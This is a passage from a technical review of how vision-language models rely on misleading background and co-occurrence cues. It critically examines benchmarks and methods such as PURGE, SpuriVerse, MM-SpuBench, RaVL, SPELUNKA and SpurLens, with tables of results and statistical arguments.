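| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9% → 86.1% | 72.4% → 79.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% → 68.2% | 97.6% → 98.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 75.5% | 91.0% → 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% → 73.8% | 87.4% → 87.7% | 21.4% |

All nine models recognised the companion less often after the edit, by 1.8 to 8.1 points, and made fewer false claims about absent objects, by 0.2 to 10.2 points. Both changes would be expected if the removed object had encouraged "yes" answers about its usual companions, but also if the models answered "no" more often to edited pictures in general. A control edit could separate the two explanations by replacing the object with something else that often accompanies the companion, such as one skier with another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge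 that the generator can leave artefacts or damage neighbouring objects, but do not report such a control.

The share of missed replacements is harder to interpret, because Qwen2.5-VL missed more of the companion objects in the unedited photographs (30.0%) than of the replacements (27.3%). The model seems to answer "no" readily, which would also explain why it did so well on absent objects. Xu and colleagues instead infer from the missed replacements that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be more susceptible to misleading associations than older ones.

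### Unlearning the background

As mentioned earlier, further training can weaken the tie between an object and its usual background. The method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, called PURGE, combines such training with tests before and after. It sorts examples into a "retain" set, on which the model should keep its answers, and a "forget" set, on which it should give up an answer. Training then minimises:

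total loss = loss on the retain set + λ × loss on the forget set

The number λ controls how strongly training pushes the model to forget. The most successful version, negative preference optimisation, has a large forget loss when an unwanted answer is still as probable as it was in the original model.

PURGE builds the two sets in three ways. PURGE-D uses the object mask to make object-only pictures for the retain set and background-only pictures for the forget set. PURGE-H asks the model whether an object is in the picture, before and after inpainting removes it, and sorts the answers into four cases:

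| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Correct detection: retain | Missed object: forget |
| Object absent | Hallucination: forget | Correct rejection: retain |

PURGE-M uses unedited photographs and sorts them by object and cue. If the object is a boat and the cue is water, photographs of boats without water go into the retain set, and photographs of water without boats go into the forget set.

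The researchers trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on about 16,000 examples per method. They also tested how often a model reported an object as present in pictures that showed only its usual surroundings. The ranges cover the three versions of PURGE.

| Pictures without the object | "Yes" before unlearning | "Yes" after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Object masked out | 61.2% | 12.3–21.4% |
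| Object removed by inpainting | 64.8% | 15.8–22.5% |
| Photographs with the cue only | 56.0% | 14.9–19.8% |

After PURGE-M, the share of free descriptions with a hallucinated object also fell, from 41.2% to 11.3% for LLaVA, from 32.4% to 9.6% for Qwen3-VL and from 36.2% to 20.7% for Qwen3.5. LLaVA gave wrong answers after unlearning to only 12 of 4,000 POPE questions that it had answered correctly before.

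In a second test, the effect of the cue itself changed less. The researchers sorted 6,332 photographs from the training collection into the four combinations of object and cue. The table shows how often PURGE-M answered "yes", calculated from their accuracy figures.

| "Yes" answers, before → after | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 60% → 83% | 70% → 87% | 61% → 72% |
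| Object without cue | 52% → 77% | 65% → 80% | 62% → 75% |
| Cue without object | 68% → 41% | 54% → 37% | 53% → 42% |
| Neither | 55% → 30% | 42% → 25% | 42% → 32% |

The models became much better at telling whether the object was present, but when it was absent, the cue still made "yes" more likely by about as much as before. The difference between the last two rows went from 13 to 11 points for LLaVA, stayed at 12 for Qwen3-VL and went from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5. Most of the false "yes" answers also occurred without the cue, so a general tendency to answer "yes" explains more of them than the background does. The four groups contain different photographs, which makes this comparison weaker than one between edited pairs.

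The edited pairs in Causal-HalBench give a somewhat better result. After unlearning with PURGE-M, replacing an object reduced LLaVA's accuracy on that object's companion by 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 before, and Qwen3-VL's by 0.7, compared with 3.5. However, the edit increased LLaVA's errors by about a fifth both before and after unlearning, while the relative increase for Qwen3-VL fell from 19% to 8%.

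The figures from before unlearning are also surprisingly poor. LLaVA answered "yes" more often when only the cue was present than when the object was also present. It scored 67.2% on POPE's random questions and 77.6% on the adversarial ones, which should be harder. Xu and colleagues measured 87.1% on POPE for a version of the same model with a different language model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to answer this type of question.

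### Where the association sits

The training did not change the image encoders of LLaVA and the Qwen models. It adjusted only small additions to the language model and, in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the *projector*, which converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Each encoder therefore produced the same output for a given picture before and after training. That output must already have contained enough information to answer many of the questions correctly, but the later stages had not used it.

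This does not show that the association between object and background arose in those later stages. The encoder may mix the water into its representation of a boat, and the projector may have learned to compensate. The projector does seem to matter, since LLaVA's share of captions with hallucinated objects fell to 29.1% when the researchers adjusted only the language model and to 11.3% when they also trained the projector. They do not claim to have found a single origin for the association.

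Better answers also don't show that the association is gone, since a model can learn to suppress an answer it would otherwise give. One could check this by training the model a little further on ordinary photographs. If the old errors came back much faster than a model would learn them from scratch, the association was probably still there.

In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, the researchers did retrain CLIP's image encoder, and worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on their version of the data reached 77.1%, so most of that gain does not depend on unlearning.

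### Outlines and other traces

Blacking out an object can leave clues to what it was. One of the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes correctly classified 55.8% of images when a black silhouette replaced the object, but only 34.0% when a black rectangle did. The rectangle also hides more of the background, so the outline may not account for the whole difference. The rectangle itself can also be a clue. A network trained only on objects against black reached about 23% accuracy on images with a rectangle, compared with 11% for random guessing. Its training images had no natural backgrounds, so it probably used the rectangle's size and shape.

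PURGE-D's masked pictures have the same weakness, because a boat-shaped hole in a lake suggests a boat. But the outlines are probably not the main reason for the false "yes" answers, because these were about as common when the hole was filled by inpainting.

Inpainting can fail to remove the object completely. When the PURGE researchers ran an object detector on 5,000 of their inpainted pictures, it still found the object in 19.9% of them. If the object really was visible in all of these, and the model answered "yes" each time, the rate of false "yes" answers before unlearning would be about 56% instead of 64.8%. The detector may often have been wrong, since the researchers found no failures in the tenth of their data that they inspected themselves.

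Shadows, reflections and light can also remain after an object is removed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes pictures in which the red glare of a removed vehicle's taillights is still visible. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), removal methods that learn from pairs of pictures with and without an object can erase such effects, as long as the effects lie inside the mask.

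Visible seams are another problem. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) describes how some generators slightly shift a picture's colours, which leaves an edge where the new part meets the old. Bersch and colleagues measured jumps in brightness and colour around the pasted objects in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures. Adjusting for these jumps barely changed the decline in accuracy, from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 steps of distance.

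*What Do They See?* (2026) prefers realistic inpainting to black patches or blurring because it keeps pictures closer to those the model learned from. But even a perfect edit can produce a strange picture when the combination itself is odd, such as a shark in a living room. Bersch and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as lighting or perspective that does not suit the object.

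### Generators with the same associations

Image generators also learn from photographs, so they may add the objects that a researcher wants to keep out. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting for this reason. They warned that a generator filling a hole in a picture of a flower might put an insect there. A model that answered "insect" would then be correct, but it would seem to be relying on the flower. *CrimEdit* reports that simple inpainting models often draw unwanted objects inside the mask.

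*Visual Jenga* (2025) uses these associations, and works only because its image generator has learned what usually appears together. It removes one object at a time from a picture, has the generator fill the hole repeatedly, and measures how varied the results are. If the generator keeps drawing much the same thing, the rest of the scene strongly implies the missing object.

The same tendency can make conflict cases scarce. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the researchers rejected many generated pictures that were meant to show unusual attributes or arrangements. They consider this consistent with a preference for familiar ones, although they also rejected pictures that were ambiguous or poor in quality. If the pictures kept are the less unusual ones, a test will underestimate how often a model fails on real conflict cases.

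One check is to repeat the experiment with a different image generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures an object's importance by how much descriptions of a scene change when the object is removed. The researchers edited all 1,306 scenes again with an inpainting model of a different design and retested 19 vision-language models. The gap between people and models remained, so the result is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of one generator. However, two generators that learned from similar photographs may still share an association. Photographing the same object in both settings would avoid that problem but yield far fewer pictures.

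## Benchmarks built from models' own mistakes

Researchers can build a benchmark from a model's wrong answers to ordinary test questions by identifying which errors were caused by a misleading cue. Editing background cues, by contrast, requires them to guess first which cues matter. That is hard for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data to count what occurs together. Starting from errors requires no access to the training data, and the cues come from real photographs. However, this method cannot find cases where a model relied on the background and answered correctly, and one model's mistakes may not be typical of others.

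### From 55,911 questions to 124 cases

Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing test sets and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then gave it these mistakes with the correct answers, and it attributed 1,717 of the errors to a misleading cue. This was a weak filter, because the instructions already stated that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation". Two team members reviewed these cases, kept 194 and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.

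For each of the 194 cases, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence scene descriptions. The same answer was correct for both, but only one included the cue. For the question about the weather, both scenes would be sunny and only one would contain an umbrella. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched the descriptions. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) then answered the question for all 20 pictures. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one model was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue, which left 124.

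This last test varies the cue, which makes SpuriVerse more than a collection of hard questions. However, the generator created each image from scratch instead of editing a common original, so the two sets can differ in ways besides the cue.

The finished test set has 124 cases, each consisting of the original photograph, called the *anchor*, and the ten generated pictures with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The 124 cases are 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but this does not estimate how often cues mislead it, because GPT-4o may have failed to recognise what misled it in many of its other errors.

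Many of the cases are not about the background. With help from GPT-4.5, the researchers sorted them into six categories:

| Category | Example of the error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visual predominance | Describing a jumping figure in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner | 37.1% |
| Object co-occurrence | Calling a person with ski poles a skier when they are walking | 33.1% |
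| Contextual cues | Calling a person wet because they are near a lake | at most 28% for these three together |
| Physical properties | Taking a scarf for a stuffed toy | |
| Visual resemblance | Taking a mannequin for a person | |
| Spatial relationships | Seeing a kick because two people's legs are close together | 2 cases |

Contextual cues therefore account for at most 28% of SpuriVerse. If nearby objects also count as background cues, the share is between a third and 61%. In the largest category, the model attends to the wrong part of the picture, which can happen without any learned association between a setting and an answer.

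### Scores below chance

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, ten of which are shown in the table. Random guessing would score 40.7%, because many questions have only two options. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the four source test sets.

| Model | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
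| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the anchors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored highest at 35.0%, although the paper's abstract attributes the best result to closed models.

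Scores below chance are partly a result of how the test was built. GPT-4o got every anchor wrong when the researchers collected them, so it would have scored zero if its answers never varied between runs. It scored 17.3%, so it did not repeat some of its original errors. The researchers did not use the other models to choose the anchors. If those models' errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, they would have done about as well on the anchors as on ordinary questions. Many did worse, so something in these questions leads them to the same wrong answers. It could be the cue, but a wrong answer key would have the same effect. Selecting questions that a good model got wrong also selects questions with mistakes in the key, though the human review should have removed most of these.

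The generated pictures avoid this problem because the researchers had them drawn to fit the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compare scores on these pictures with scores on ordinary questions and attribute the 33–52 point gap to the cue. But the ordinary questions cover other subjects and may be easier. The pictures generated without the cue would be a much better comparison, preferably tested on models that were not used to select the cases.

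The ranking of the models is also uncertain. With 124 anchors, a score of 35% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Llama-3.2-11B scored 37.9% in Yang and colleagues' preprint but 25.3% later, while LLaVA-1.6 went from 15.3% to 29.7%. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### How many cases could pass by luck

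A 30-point gap between two groups of ten pictures is a difference of only three answers, and each case had three chances to show one. The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from Yang and colleagues. Suppose that the cue has no effect, that every model is right half the time and that all answers are independent. Let X be a model's number of correct answers on the ten pictures without the cue, and Y its number on the ten with it. Then:

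P(one model passes the case) = P(X − Y ≥ 3) ≈ 0.132

P(at least one of three passes it) = 1 − (1 − 0.132)³ ≈ 0.35

If none of the 194 cues had any effect, about 67 cases would be expected to pass by chance. In fact, 124 passed, far too many for chance alone to explain. If every case with a real effect passed and the others passed at the chance rate, about 87 of the 194 cues had a real effect, and about 37 of the 124 cases in SpuriVerse passed by chance.

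These figures depend on the assumptions. If the models were right 80% of the time, only about 42 cases would pass by luck. Fewer would also pass by luck if the three models tended to fail on the same pictures. More could pass if pictures drawn from the same description shared an accidental feature, such as a person who is always small and far away.

One could estimate the number of lucky passes directly by counting the cases in which a model did at least 30 points *better* with the cue. If cues never help, such cases must come from chance or from other differences between the pictures. Raising the threshold to 50 points would also reduce the expected number of lucky passes from 67 to about 12.

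Selection also exaggerates the effect in the cases that remain. A cue that lowers accuracy by 20 points is kept if the measured gap happens to be 30, but not if it happens to be 10. New pictures for the same 124 cases would probably show smaller gaps.

### Warning the model

Yang and colleagues tried two prompt changes. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they told it that the image might contain misleading features and asked it to describe those features first, then answer without using them.

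| Model | Anchors, direct question | Anchors, step by step | Anchors, with warning | Ordinary questions, direct → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 80.5% → 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% | 69.6% → 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 70.2% → 72.2% |

Yang and colleagues stress that even the best of these scores is only 11 points above chance, and conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution. But the warning raised accuracy on the anchors by 14–26 points while barely changing accuracy on ordinary questions. If it had merely made the models more likely to reject their first answers, accuracy on ordinary questions would have fallen, because those answers are usually right. The models must therefore often have had access to the core evidence without basing their answers on it.

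Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, tested this more directly by separating perception from reasoning. In their system, a language model that never receives the image sends short factual questions, such as "Is the mug red?", to a vision-language model and infers the answer from the replies. The vision-language model refuses any question that calls for inference.

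| SpuriVerse accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Reasons step by step, then answers | 47.4% | 38.9% |
| Replies to an untrained language model | 46.3% | 44.4% |
| Replies to a trained language model | 53.8% | 46.5% |

The training used 641 questions from other test sets. With Qwen, separating the two tasks outperformed step-by-step reasoning only after the language model had received this training. When the researchers also let Qwen answer questions that require inference, the trained system's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.4% on SpuriVerse but rose slightly on everyday questions. The effect is small, but it is what one would expect if the vision-language model's inferences draw on misleading cues that its simple observations do not.

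Perception errors are still common. Human reviewers examined a sample of 100 wrong answers from three test sets and traced 56 to the vision-language model, which had either misdescribed the picture or refused a question it should have answered.

### Fine-tuning and the position of the answer

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on part of SpuriVerse and tested them on the rest. They split the data by case, so the models had not trained on the cues in the test. The table averages five such splits, each with about 25 test anchors.

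| Training data | Llama: anchors | Llama: ordinary | Qwen: anchors | Qwen: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Anchors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

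Training on the generated pictures nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on the anchors, from 41.6% to 80.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points. Training on ordinary questions had much less effect, so practice with the format explains little of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of not being distracted by a dominant cue. As they replaced more of the ordinary training questions with generated pictures, accuracy rose on unseen cases and fell on ordinary questions.

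However, the models may simply have learned to favor option B, which Ye and colleagues noticed is the correct answer to more than 60% of the questions in SpuriVerse. Always picking B would therefore beat all 15 models in the original test without using the picture. B may be correct so often because many of the questions can be answered yes or no, with "no" as option B. Misleading cues often suggest that something is present or happening when it is not, so they would mostly cause errors on questions whose correct answer is "no".

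Fine-tuning on such data rewards a model for choosing B. That could explain all of Llama's gain from training on anchors, which brought it to 59.2%. It cannot fully explain the 80.0% after training on generated pictures, but it may have contributed, along with the previously mentioned tendency to avoid the obvious answer. Choosing B too often would also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Repeating the fine-tuning with the options in random order would remove the advantage of choosing B.

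Ye and colleagues shuffled the options before all their tests, including those in the table above. They also fine-tuned the two vision-language models on their 641 questions, after removing examples that a model could solve by easy shortcuts. Accuracy on SpuriVerse went from 37.5% to 34.8% for Qwen and from 39.8% to 40.2% for Llama. Removing easy shortcuts from a small training set was evidently not enough to improve accuracy much. The large gains in the earlier experiment came from examples in which the cue pointed to a wrong answer.

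### MM-SpuBench

*MM-SPUBENCH* starts from CLIP's errors instead of GPT-4o's. The researchers had a large CLIP model classify photographs, drawings and deliberately degraded images from several public collections. For the main set of questions, they kept an ObjectNet image if the correct class was not among CLIP's five best guesses but was among its ten best. The second condition was meant to exclude images with a wrong label or too little of the object visible. For the other collections, the correct class had to be outside the top three but within the top 40.

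OpenAI's GPT-4V received each image with the correct class and CLIP's wrong guesses. It listed features of the object and features that might have misled CLIP, then assigned the image to at most two of nine types of bias: background, co-occurring objects, texture and noise, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, perspective, and shape. It then wrote a question that referred to the object only by its position or surroundings. For a picture of a boot in a bathroom, the question was what is standing next to the hygiene products, and the options were a container for liquids, a small piece of furniture, a personal hygiene accessory and "a footwear object". After the researchers removed questions that conflicted with human knowledge, 2,400 remained.

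Unlike SpuriVerse, this procedure never changes the cue. CLIP's mistake shows that an image is hard, but only GPT-4V's judgement links the mistake to the background, and the instructions again presupposed a spurious correlation. That assumption is doubtful for CLIP, since *Concept Regions Matter* traced few of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background. Yang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the feature that best identifies an object, and they object that a model could pick a misleading feature and still recognise the object by its core features. This objection is weaker for questions like the one about the boot, where the options describe the object itself.

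### How bias in images might spread to answers

*MM-SPUBENCH* also contains a proposition about how a correlation in images carries over to a model that combines images and text. Let z be a misleading attribute, c the correct answer, x the core evidence in the image and y the core part of the text. The proposition assumes:

images: p(z | c, x) ≫ p(z | x)

text: p(z | c, y) ≈ p(z | y)

In images, then, knowing the answer makes the attribute much more likely, while in text it makes hardly any difference. The proposition also assumes that image and text are only weakly correlated, and it concludes:

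p(z | x, y, c) ≫ p(z | x, y)

If this were right, varied and balanced text could not cancel a correlation in the images. The derivation treats x and y as independent, both overall and once z or c is known. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(z | x, y, c) / p(z | x, y) ≈ [p(z | c, x) / p(z | x)] × [p(z | c, y) / p(z | y)] × [p(z) / p(z | c)]

The assumption about images makes the first factor large, and the assumption about text makes the second about 1. The published derivation omits the last factor because one step replaces p(z | c) with p(z). This step is correct only if the attribute is equally common for every answer, which means the attribute and the answer have no overall correlation. When they are correlated, the last factor is below 1 and can cancel the first.

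Suppose water appears in 10% of all pictures but in 90% of those for which the answer is "boat". The object is too blurred to be informative, but the wording of the question makes clear that the answer is "boat". Both assumptions hold. With the image alone, learning the answer raises the probability of water from 10% to 90%. With the text alone, the probability stays at 90% because the text already reveals the answer. It also stays at 90% with the image and text together, so the conclusion is false.

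The proposition therefore needs a further assumption. It is also hard to accept that image and text are weakly correlated, since a picture of a boot and a sentence about it are both about the boot. Even a corrected version would describe only the data and could not show that a model relies on the attribute.

### Scores on MM-SpuBench

The table shows zero-shot accuracy for some of the models tested in 2024. Random guessing would give 25%.

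| Model | Background | Co-occurring objects | Relative size | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 83.6% | 85.3% | 67.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.4% | 83.7% | 64.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.1% | 63.5% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 78.7% | 80.6% | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 34.2% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

The stronger models did better on questions about backgrounds and co-occurring objects than on questions about relative size. This doesn't show that backgrounds mislead them less than relative size does, because each question type has its own images and questions. GPT-4V may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. LLaVA may have been at a disadvantage because it uses a CLIP encoder and the researchers kept only images that CLIP had misclassified.

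GPT-4o scored 78.0% on this benchmark but 17.3% on the SpuriVerse anchors. Much of this difference must come from how the questions were selected, because SpuriVerse's came from GPT-4o's own errors and this benchmark's came from CLIP's. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4o relies on misleading cues in ordinary use.

According to its abstract, the revised version of *MM-SPUBENCH* uses human-verified data and adds a measure based on likelihoods, Conditional Generation Likelihood Advantage. It still reports that models rely on spurious correlations.

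For newer models, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports scores of 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The later Qwen model scored lower, so progress on this test is not steady. The same paper reports 59.7% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, but a LLaVA-1.6 model of that size scored 32.6% in the original study. The two LLaVA models may be built on different language models, and the prompts may also differ, but a 27-point gap means that scores from different papers cannot safely be compared.

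In the unlearning paper, training with PURGE-M raised accuracy on MM-SpuBench to 88.7% for Qwen3-VL and 64.3% for Qwen3.5. The gains suggest that some of the models' errors came from relying on an object's usual surroundings, although the models may also have become better at recognising objects in general.

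## Finding cues that nobody named in advance

Most of the tests so far require researchers to suspect a particular cue in advance. A researcher who replaces a background has to choose the new one, and PURGE-M can sort photographs only after somebody has paired each object with a cue. Some cues are hard to guess. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that one CLIP model's accuracy on baby pacifiers falls by 69.1% when there is no baby in the picture, a drop that a researcher testing only for kitchens and beaches would have missed.

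To find cues that nobody named in advance, researchers can compare a model's outputs across many pictures and look for what the pictures with unusual outputs have in common. They can also examine the model's internals to see which parts of a picture influence an answer.

### Grouping a model's errors

An early approach was to sort a model's errors into groups that people can recognise. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a CLIP-like model to place inputs and phrases in the same space. It looks for clusters of similar inputs on which the tested model makes similar errors, and describes each cluster with a nearby phrase. In tests on 1,235 settings with a known group of difficult inputs, it found the group in 36% of them. Some of these groups were rare or mislabelled examples and did not involve shortcuts.

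A group of misclassified pictures does not show which part of each picture caused the error. In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) therefore divide pictures into regions, cluster similar regions and compute two numbers for each cluster:

- The *influence score* covers misclassified pictures that contain such a region. It is the share of them in which the region that best matches the wrong answer belongs to the cluster.
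- The *performance gap* compares accuracy on pictures of the same class with and without such a region.

If a model associates flowers with butterflies, flower regions should score high on both. The researchers tested RaVL on 654 models that had learned a known correlation. On average, 61.8% of its top ten results contained the right cue, compared with 21.2% for random selection and 17.1% for Domino, which was designed to find groups of whole images.

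To identify errors, both methods need the correct answer for every test picture. They therefore cannot be used for tasks without a single correct answer, such as searching a collection for "a good person".

### Comparing top results with the whole collection

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid the need for correct answers by examining how a model ranks pictures for a search query. Their method has four steps:

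1. A captioning model describes every picture in the collection.
2. A language model extracts short phrases, called *entities*, from the captions. Examples are "smiling" and "brick wall". A clustering step merges phrases with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television".
3. The model under test ranks the pictures by how well they match the query.
4. For each entity e, the researchers compute how much more common it is among the top-ranked pictures:

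Δ(e) = share of top-ranked captions that mention e − share of all captions that mention e

They generally report an entity if the difference is at least 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

The captions contain errors, but a short proof shows that these need not reverse the result. Let p be the true share of pictures that contain the entity. The captioner mentions it in a share α of the pictures that contain it and, by mistake, in a share β of those that do not. The expected share of captions that mention it is then:

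αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

Subtracting the share for the whole collection from the share for the top-ranked pictures cancels the first β:

expected observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

As long as α is greater than β, which means that the captioner does better than chance, the expected difference has the right sign.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of people, and a model ranks them for the query "happy person". Balloons appear in 10% of all the photographs and 40% of the top 100. The captioner mentions balloons in 70% of the photographs that show them and 5% of the others. Captions should then mention balloons in 31% of the top 100 and 11.5% of the whole collection. The difference in the captions is 19.5 points, smaller than the 30-point difference in the photographs, but it still correctly indicates that balloons are more common in the top 100.

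With few pictures, the observed difference can still have the wrong sign by chance. Parent and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of this. For the top 100 of 2,000 pictures, the bound guarantees the right sign with 95% probability only when the expected observed difference is more than about 15 points. Many of the differences they report are smaller, so the evidence for those comes from the confidence intervals.

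### What over-representation can show

The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures and the whole collection. This assumption fails if the model ranks pictures higher when they are easier to caption. Suppose 30% of people smile in both sets. The captioner detects 80% of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures, where faces are large and sharp, but only 50% in the whole collection. If it also reports a smile for 5% of the people who are not smiling, captions will mention smiling in 27.5% of the top-ranked pictures and 18.5% of all pictures. The method would then report a 9-point difference even though the true rates are equal.

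A real difference also does not show that the model relies on the cue. In the invented collection used earlier to explain PMI, 500 of 1,000 photographs show happy people, and 180 of those 500 were taken at parties. If a model judged happiness perfectly from faces alone, party photographs would make up about 36% of its top results for "happy", compared with 20% of the collection, even though the model never used the balloons.

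This problem is smaller when the query fits every picture equally well. Parent and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person". In the top results from AIMv2, an image-text model, "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common than in the whole collection, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. Since every picture shows a person, neither should affect the ranking.

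They repeated the search on a second collection of faces, UTKFace. Of the 15 combinations of entity and model that had passed the test on FairFace and also occurred in UTKFace, 14 showed a difference in the same direction. The exception was "smiling" for one CLIP model, which was 8.7 points below the collection's average on FairFace but 2.0 points above it on UTKFace. Some of the 14 differences were small on UTKFace, such as the one for "shirt", which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The researchers conclude that the associations belong to the models rather than to one collection. However, a captioning error that varies with the ranking could also recur in a second collection.

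Their best evidence that CLIP relies on a cue comes from one they added. They turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then used CLIP to rank the whole set for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was black and white, which would happen by chance about one time in a million. Because they chose the pictures at random, the lack of colour must have lowered those pictures' ranking. Lack of colour may still be reasonable evidence that a television is not expensive, since a black-and-white photograph suggests an old one.

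Parent and colleagues also tested whether the entities they found predict which pictures a model ranks in the top 5%. They gave a simple classifier the similarity between each picture and 16 entities. Its average *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen top picture above a randomly chosen other picture, was 0.93 over six queries. Guessing would give 0.5. For "jewelry", the AUROC was also 0.93, compared with 0.69–0.80 for adapted versions of older methods. A high AUROC shows that the entities describe the ranking well, but not that they are misleading cues, because "ring" and "necklace" would help predict the top results for "jewelry" even if the model worked perfectly.

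### Letting a language model propose cues

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, search for cues in models that write answers. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with it, and filters remove unsuitable suggestions. An object detector then ranks photographs by how confidently it finds each suggested cue. The researchers ask the tested model whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking, using three wordings of the question. They compute two gaps for each cue:

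recognition gap = "yes" rate with the cue − "yes" rate without it, when the object is present

hallucination gap = "yes" rate with the cue − "yes" rate without it, when the object is absent

For each object, they keep the cue with the largest gap. The table shows average results on MSCOCO photographs.

| Model | "Yes" when object is present, with cue → without | "Yes" when object is absent, with cue → without |
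|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% → 80.1% | 13.5% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% → 86.4% | 6.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% → 80.0% | 18.1% → 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% → 79.6% | 21.8% → 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% → 67.6% | 11.2% → 1.4% |

LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder, which led the model to report birds that were not there. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses.

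SpurLens compares photographs that have the same correct answer. This avoids the problem with the party photographs, where the cue was more common because more of the people were happy. But the photographs still differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be partly hidden or an unfamiliar model, which would make it harder to recognise in any setting.

Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 88% of photographs whatever else they show, and researchers test 20 unrelated cues with 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. The largest of the 20 gaps would still be about 9 points on average, by chance. The recognition gaps in the table are 10–20 points, so selection may account for much of some of them. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect. Choosing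 the cue on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

The detector could also have a background bias and report a feeder wherever it detects a garden. This is probably a minor problem, because human annotators agreed with its judgements in 93% of the sampled MSCOCO cases and 90% of the sampled ImageNet cases. A bigger limitation is that SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests and the detector can locate, so the filters remove "sunlight", for example, because it is hard to detect. SPELUNKA can find any cue that a caption mentions, including a lack of colour.

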